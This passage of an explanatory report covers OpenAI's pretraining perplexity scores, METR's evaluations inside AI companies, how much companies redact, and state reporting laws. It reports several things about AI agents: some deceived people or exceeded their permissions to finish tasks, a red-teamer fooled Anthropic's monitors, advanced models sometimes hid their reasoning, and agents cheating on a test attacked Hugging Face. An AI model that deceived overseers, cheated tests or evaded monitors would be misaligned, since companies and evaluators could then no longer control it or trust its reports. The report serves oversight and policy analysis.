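Public benchmarks had not shown this pattern. Epoch AI's index rose throughout the flat period, and from April 2024 it rose faster than before. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Benchmark scores combine these gains with gains from pretraining, so outsiders could not see that pretraining progress had resumed in 2026.

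People who thought in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore roughly right about the scores of OpenAI's main models, but wrong if they expected the stall to last. Raschka, who argued against them at the time, sees the chart as support for his view. The larger GPT-4.5 did score better, so the flat period may also have resulted from OpenAI choosing to build cheaper models.

OpenAI's staff could follow the steep fall during 2026, but the public learned of it only in late November. OpenAI could have published the scores much sooner, because a company can score a base model as soon as pretraining ends, before post-training and pre-release safety tests. If companies published these scores promptly, outsiders would learn of a stronger model before there was a product to test.

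The chart also compares a released model with an unreleased one on the same test, which neither the mathematical proofs nor the employees' accounts did. It shows that a capability gap existed at OpenAI in November, at least in pretraining. But nobody outside the company can tell from the scores how much the two models differ in what they can do.

### Whether the fall could be an artefact

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code because it relies most on those scores. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

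Code is a questionable choice of test because companies have put more emphasis on code when training recent models. A model trained on more code would predict code better even if it were no better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a weak indicator of their general ability, given what OpenAI trained them on.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the log-perplexity of models with public parameters on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, which suggests that testing on code does not distort the picture much. This evidence is indirect, because the study included none of OpenAI's closed models. Each collection also combined three datasets, and Ivanov found that scores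 on single datasets sometimes agreed less closely, whereas OpenAI used a single company's code.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would then be better than GPT-4, which would mean that models improved somewhat during the period when the curve was flat.

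That error would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. A greater emphasis on code could explain some of it. The fall is probably real, since it coincides with large advances in mathematics and hacking, but its size is too uncertain to give to two decimal places.

### What caused the fall

In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

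METR had reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, attributing about 80% of the recent acceleration there to AI. Both conclusions could be right. METR was estimating the causes of a rise in general capability, and had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main one. Pachocki was explaining a change in pretraining alone, and OpenAI says greater investment in compute was one of the main causes. But both attributions are judgements that outsiders cannot check, and OpenAI gave no breakdown of the causes.

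Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. This would help a great deal in telling gradual progress from a software-driven intelligence explosion. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute lowered the score by 0.05 with unchanged methods, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take a thousandfold increase. If OpenAI had used that much more compute, hardware could explain the whole fall. If it had used only a hundred times as much, better methods would have contributed as much as another tenfold increase in compute. Outsiders would still need to know whether people or AI systems had devised those methods.

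As published, the chart is weak evidence of an explosion. A company that spent heavily on chips and had several research projects mature at once could produce the same curve without a self-sustaining loop. But the chart is evidence against the idea that progress happens in public view, because OpenAI's main measure of pretraining changed direction months before outsiders knew.

Pachocki's argument that a loop could start soon depends on an analogy with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76. Solutions then began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research "as soon as 2027", because researchers there have often overlooked simple ideas for years. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, describes the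 resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the score and models with lower scores are better at finding clever ideas.

Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and those experiments need chips. The sudden change in mathematics is therefore a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about when it might happen.

Pachocki expects that as scores fall further, the main methods of checking models for misalignment will become less reliable and models will get better at recognising when they are being tested. If he is right, a test that finds no misalignment would be less reassuring for a model scoring 0.70 than for one scoring 0.90.

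### What a score leaves out

Log-perplexity does not reflect the effects of post-training or of reasoning at the time of use. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses and says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 has nearly the same score as GPT-4, although it was far more capable.

Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure misses. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace did not depend on better pretraining scores. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such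 as OpenAI's.

The lowest achievable score, or floor, is also unknown. No model could reach 0, because every text contains something unpredictable, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer gives to a variable. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects that near the floor, scores will fall more slowly while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, someone who saw the curve flatten could mistake rapid progress for a slowdown.

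Researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. A model gets a low score by predicting what an author wrote, whether or not the author was right.

A low score also doesn't guarantee a useful product. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra. Users found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what they wanted. It tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, run at its second-highest setting, on the Artificial Analysis index, a public ranking that combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's large improvement in pretraining had not given it a clear lead, though Anthropic's pretraining may have improved as much.

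Mowshowitz also questions whether lower log-perplexity caused the breakthrough in mathematics. Nearly everything about AI models has improved over time, so almost any two measures of them will be correlated. OpenAI could test the link by giving an older base model the same post-training as the model that scored 0.76, then testing it on the same problems. If the older model solved almost none of them, the case that pretraining caused the breakthrough would be much stronger.

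### Comparing OpenAI with other companies

Microsoft was the first company after OpenAI to publish a comparable figure. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the company's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, which corresponds to a typical probability of 44%. He placed it "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman considers the numbers directly comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and the two companies use the same tokenizer.

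The score Microsoft reported in late November was therefore roughly that of a model OpenAI's customers were already using in July. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Microsoft, because OpenAI's models may have trained on other code from the same company, which would help them predict its style.

Suleyman's comparison also suggests that the abilities in OpenAI's account do not appear at sharp thresholds. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol at around 0.82, just below the level that Pachocki associates with transformative abilities. Yet agents running that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and two mathematicians used it for their published results on fluid equations. Both cases involved much besides the base model, including many agents in the attack and expert guidance in the mathematics.

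Comparing most companies' scores directly with OpenAI's would be misleading. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's score per token. If OpenAI's tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.80 per token, the total is 800. If another company's tokenizer divides the same file into 1,300 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total but score only 0.62 per token. It would appear to have passed the 0.68 to 0.70 range that Pachocki is worried about.

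Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total by the size of the file, so it does not depend on the tokenizer. Companies would also need a shared set of test data. He says Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data was a special case.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if nobody could yet compare them with OpenAI's, since the trend within one company is the most useful part. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hoped other companies would follow. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspects METR's full report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures, but says he has no inside information.

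By 30 November Mowshowitz had reported no figures from either company. He thought securities law might keep Anthropic from answering before 14 December. Early in December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The summary in Mowshowitz's *AI #197* covers the essay's proposals for legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken alone, and mentions no pretraining scores. A company under legal restrictions might stay quiet whatever its scores were, so Anthropic's silence is poor evidence about whether its own curve has fallen as steeply.

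### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching it, companies would set the next limit. They would also agree on how to evaluate such powerful models by the time anyone first uses them, whether internally or after release.

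Sam Altman supported the idea and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. He presented it as a way to advance the voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies had signed in September. But Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

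If Ivanov's result holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of AI progress, because companies would keep improving their models through post-training. He thinks that might still be worthwhile. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, objects that companies could also evade the limit by deliberately worsening their scores with little loss of useful ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some correct tokens. Manheim thinks pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily spoil its score on a known dataset.

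Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers a limit on perplexity to one on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company with better methods could keep building stronger models under a fixed compute limit, whereas a perplexity limit would restrict the strength of the base model however the company achieved it.

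Stein-Perlman's other objection matters more for what outsiders could see. A company that stopped at an agreed score could keep developing better methods without training a model that used them. Its published scores would stay level while its ability to build a much stronger model grew, and outsiders would find out only when the limit was lifted or someone broke it.

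## Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI chose which pretraining scores to publish, and outsiders could not check them. An outside evaluator can check such claims if the company provides access. During 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study models and records that the public could not see. Anthropic later gave METR staff laptops and office space. How much the public learned depended on what the evaluators saw and how much each company controlled what the evaluators published.

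### Four companies' best internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with the four companies. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May.

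Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of METR's public report a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to block it.

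METR assessed companies over a set period rather than one model at its launch, so the period included the first weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, before the public had heard of the model. An assessment timed to that model's general release would have been delayed indefinitely.

METR based its answer on six key facts, which it grouped under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

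On means, METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR relied on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. One of the challenges was to hack METR's infrastructure.

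This is useful evidence about internal use because it comes from an outsider with information from four companies at once. But "significant", like "widely used" in Anthropic's account of Mythos, does not specify a share of the work. The agents' weakness in strategic judgement suggests that people still had to choose the direction of research in March, which is modest evidence against an intelligence explosion then. The companies also gave METR information on trends in the pace of progress, but the executive summary includes no figure for that pace.

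METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It drew on system cards, on cases of agents cheating in its own tests, and on incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Public evidence is biased towards incidents with outside victims. The private reports partly correct this bias, but they omit incidents that the companies failed to notice.

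On opportunity, METR thought monitoring the models' reasoning would probably work. The models could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down, so a monitor could read their plans. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable. Such training would have made it a less reliable record. Existing monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality.

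A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by playing the role of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for the models of the time. That may not hold for later models, since employees told Axios in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning.

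METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

"Plausibly" is a judgement about what could have happened, so the report is not evidence that a rogue deployment occurred. It does raise the probability of the scenario of misaligned agents within a company's systems, because it removes one objection to it, that agents were not yet capable of it.

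Later events supported METR's assessment. A week after METR published it, OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs of the trouble that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents involved, so they were not a rogue deployment from the outset, but nobody had permitted the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which fits METR's finding about motive. Public system cards had already described similar behaviour on a smaller scale, so someone without METR's private access might also have been able to give such a warning.

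### How the terms of the pilot affect the evidence

METR says it made several compromises to secure the companies' cooperation. The first allowed a company to leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report therefore covers only companies that were willing to stay. If a pilot began with six companies, three of which had poor monitoring, and two of those three left, readers would see poor monitoring at one company in four when the true share was half. A company's absence from the report also tells readers little, because the company might have left, declined to take part or never been invited.

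Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice in the text.

Those redactions may have had little effect on METR's conclusions about rogue deployments, but they could have removed information that other readers need. For example, if a company redacted the share of its computing power that went to AI-driven experiments, METR might reasonably have decided that the omission did not affect its conclusions. Someone trying to detect an intelligence explosion would have wanted that number, and would not have known that METR had seen it.

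METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is ordinary caution, but it means readers can infer less from an absence of criticism. For example, if METR left out ten suspicions about a company, each 60% likely to be correct, it would on average omit six real faults and four false accusations.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Readers learn that monitoring varied in quality, for example, but the summary does not identify the companies with the weakest monitors. This matters most for detecting an intelligence explosion inside one company. The main sign would be that company pulling away from the rest, and a report that describes four companies together can conceal this even if it is accurate about the group.

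These terms mostly make companies look better, or more alike, than they would in an unrestricted report. A criticism that METR published therefore deserves more weight than the absence of one. The terms have less effect on METR's central conclusion, which METR stands by and the companies could not veto. METR thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

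METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Despite this relationship, METR published a review on 8 May criticising the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so outsiders could see how the criticism had affected the text.

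### The promise of editorial independence

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its unreleased models and internal information. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters.

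Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report their findings. The one-page White House Accord of late September listed independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not specify how companies should conduct the reviews.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that month setting out evaluators' minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. One signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

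In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after the promises. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

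Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For firms new to the work, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

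The two sources were anonymous, but the replies support part of their account, since a right to approve reports from new evaluators is a form of editorial control, whatever Anthropic's reason for it. The sources may have described an opening position that soon changed, because one of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so the restrictions were not confined to proposals.

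On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR could publish without prior approval, though Anthropic could ask for limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

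UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, could tell the public what kind of information Anthropic had removed and whether it thought the removal was justified, but could not reveal the information itself.

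The right to comment on redactions helps readers interpret omissions. When an ordinary company report gives no figure for the speed of research, readers cannot tell whether the figure did not exist, was unimportant or was alarming. If METR writes that Anthropic removed a figure that was important to METR's conclusions, readers at least know that better evidence exists and which conclusion METR thinks it supports.

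Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors at large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and something important will go unread.

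The volume of agents' work supports Krell's point. If the six evaluators each read 1,000 transcripts a week, together they would read at most one in 8,000 of the 50 million or more that Anthropic's August figures implied. They can use AI tools to search the rest, and they don't need to read everything to judge the company's policies. But if such a team reported no problems, that would be better evidence that Anthropic's safeguards generally work than that no rare incident had occurred.

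### Speed of research at Anthropic

By then METR had spent two months on a separate study, the one that found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the study, METR examined whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

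According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9x, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1x (barely any acceleration) to 2.9x.

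The calculation gave 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. At 1.4x, Anthropic would make in one year the progress that used to take about 17 months, well short of the 24 months that its policy treats as a threshold.

METR's team also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Most of those who worked on the study thought the pace had probably doubled. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR is therefore less likely to have read ambiguous data as confirming what it already believed.

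### What readers of the Anthropic study could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

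Mowshowitz reports that the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no major ones ahead but, Infobae reports, had no confidence in that conclusion. An outside economist or engineer who suspects that chips will soon limit progress therefore cannot examine the evidence on the point most important to the argument.

METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. This ambiguity makes it riskier for readers to rely on METR's description, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

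Wider checking by outside experts could give readers more reason to trust METR's conclusion, even if the conclusion stayed the same. Suppose METR would report a doubling in 80% of cases where the pace had really doubled and in 20% of cases where it had risen less. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who thought a doubling was 50% likely should move to 80% after METR reports one. If wider checking reduced that 20% to 5%, the ratio would be 16, and the same reader should move to 94%.

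METR was able to describe one important difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

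The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty. If, for example, the company privately thought there was a 40% chance that the factor was above 2, a reader who took the public statement at face value would have put that chance far too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have made this correction without seeing the private version.

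METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July.

The Anthropic study had more open terms than a review at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation, but they had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact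 sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so.

| Assessment | Period in 2026 | Company's control over publication | Could evaluators disclose redactions? | Days from end of period to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | 16 February to 16 March | Approved non-public facts and could leave silently, but could not veto the report | Yes, though METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | 64 |
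| METR and Redwood's review of monitoring at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | Public summary only, with redactions | No | 72 |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Could redact any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | 7 |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | From October | Could ask for redactions in limited categories | Yes, and METR could dispute them | Ongoing |

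The study of acceleration had the shortest delay, even though Anthropic removed so much from it. An evaluator can therefore publish quickly and still leave readers with little evidence to examine. A prompt conclusion may be more useful than a fuller account two months later to someone trying to work out which scenario is under way, because the capabilities will have changed by then.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September, and had begun well before that promise. The study's heavy redactions therefore do not prove that Anthropic broke it. The October terms allow redactions in a smaller range of areas. A future report by the embedded team will show whether Anthropic uses these allowances, particularly the one for architecture details, to remove the same kind of evidence.

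### Arguments for confidentiality and for independence

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a fuller defence reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing exactly what caused the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap". If other companies then went faster, he argued, the risks that worried METR would grow.

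This argument is strongest for evidence about how AI speeds up research. A detailed record of the methods that had doubled Anthropic's pace would be among the best evidence of a loop, but it would also help anyone who wanted to start one. A person with knowledge of past dealings described to Reuters the same overlap between valuable trade secrets and the facts needed to judge a model's risk.

The argument for redaction is weaker for numbers that describe results. NDTV reports that redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. An estimate of how fast models are improving shows a competitor where Anthropic stands but little about how it got there. OpenAI accepted a similar competitive risk when it published its pretraining scores seventeen days after METR's study appeared.

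Confidentiality can also give evaluators better access. Suppose a company shows an evaluator 80% of the relevant records and lets it publish a quarter of those. The public then gets 20% of the records, plus a conclusion based on 80%. If the company had to allow full publication and therefore showed the evaluator only 15%, the public would get less evidence and a less informed conclusion.

METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions on drafting and redaction. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit. It provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers pointed out gaps. A less persistent team, or one more anxious to be invited back, might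 have based its conclusions on the incomplete transcripts.

The main argument for editorial independence is that evaluators depend on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The companies choose who examines them and can decline to renew that access. An evaluator worried about losing it may soften a report without being asked.

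METR reduces some of the usual conflicts of interest by relying on donations and taking no payment for its assessments. However, AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR says it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. Under a similar Anthropic standard, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Evaluators under either policy still need access, which the company can withdraw at any time unless a law requires the audit.

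Redaction also makes editorial independence more important. When a company removes evidence from a report, readers can't check whether the evaluator's conclusion is too mild. If the company also controlled the conclusion, the report would be no better than the company's own public statements. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, similarly told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

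Anthropic did not control METR's conclusion in November. Shortly before Anthropic's planned share listing, METR reported that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Investors might have welcomed faster progress, but probably not the suggestion that Anthropic had already passed one of its own warning thresholds. That METR published this criticism is good evidence that it could state what it believed, but does not show whether it interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. A second evaluator with the same access could check that without more of the evidence being made public.

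## What the law requires companies to report about internal use

Outside evaluators need an AI company's permission to work inside it, but a law can require the company to report. By July 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had adopted rules that cover some internal use. Most of the reports go to officials who must keep them confidential, so the public may learn little from them.

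### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties on internal use apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

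A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

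The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A summary about those dangers can leave out the information that would best reveal an intelligence explosion. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research, the company would not have to give the state a figure for the speed-up unless its own risk assessment used one. The law also does not require companies to report what share of the research AI does, or how much of that work people check.

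Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring is included only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

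None of the break-ins that became public in 2026 clearly meets this definition. No public account of the attack on Hugging Face mentions deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI could argue that its agents were fooling a test's scorer, not subverting the company's monitoring, though a regulator could reply that an attack by hundreds of agents on a real company shows materially increased risk. California might therefore receive no incident reports for a year with several break-ins, even if every company obeyed the law.

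SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), officials can share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but may first remove what companies call trade secrets. The law does not list internal-use summaries among the reports that officials may share this way. Within the emergency office, only staff with a specific need to know may see those summaries.

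From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries. In August 2026, Cal OES's official page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, carried no summary or aggregate. The law gives no reason to expect one there, so its absence is almost no evidence about whether companies were filing. SB 53 restricts only what officials release, so a company could publish its own summary.

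The law also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. A researcher who saw AI taking over the training work would usually not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply to reports that the company had broken SB 53. The new protection does not cover conversations with reporters, which is how Mills learned about unreleased models.

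The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For any company large enough that it must submit the summaries, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York's reports and Illinois's audits

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Companies need New York's agreement to replace the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, which the state's new oversight office may pass to other government bodies.

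New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statements identify owners, offices and contacts, but they do not have to name any models. From 2028 the office must also produce an annual report on incidents. The report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of these models. It could describe trends in internal use without revealing trade secrets, though the law does not require this. The office may also consider rules that require more reporting or publication.

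New York, like California, exempts internal-use reports from public records requests, but the exemption cites section 1421 of the act, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error. Someone could still test the exemption by requesting the reports, though other trade secret protections might prevent their release.

Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same quarterly summaries, sent to the state's emergency management agency, and a 72-hour limit for incident reports. The main addition is an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance and internal controls. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

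The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final enactment, gives auditors access to all the unredacted material they reasonably need. Companies may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on site. They pay the auditor but cannot tie the fee to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted version, so they may know less than the auditor.

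An auditor could catch a company breaking its own rules. If the framework required a security team to approve each new internal model, and staff had used one without approval, the audit should record the lapse. But if the framework set no limit on how much research AI could do unsupervised, the auditor would have no rule to check the company against.

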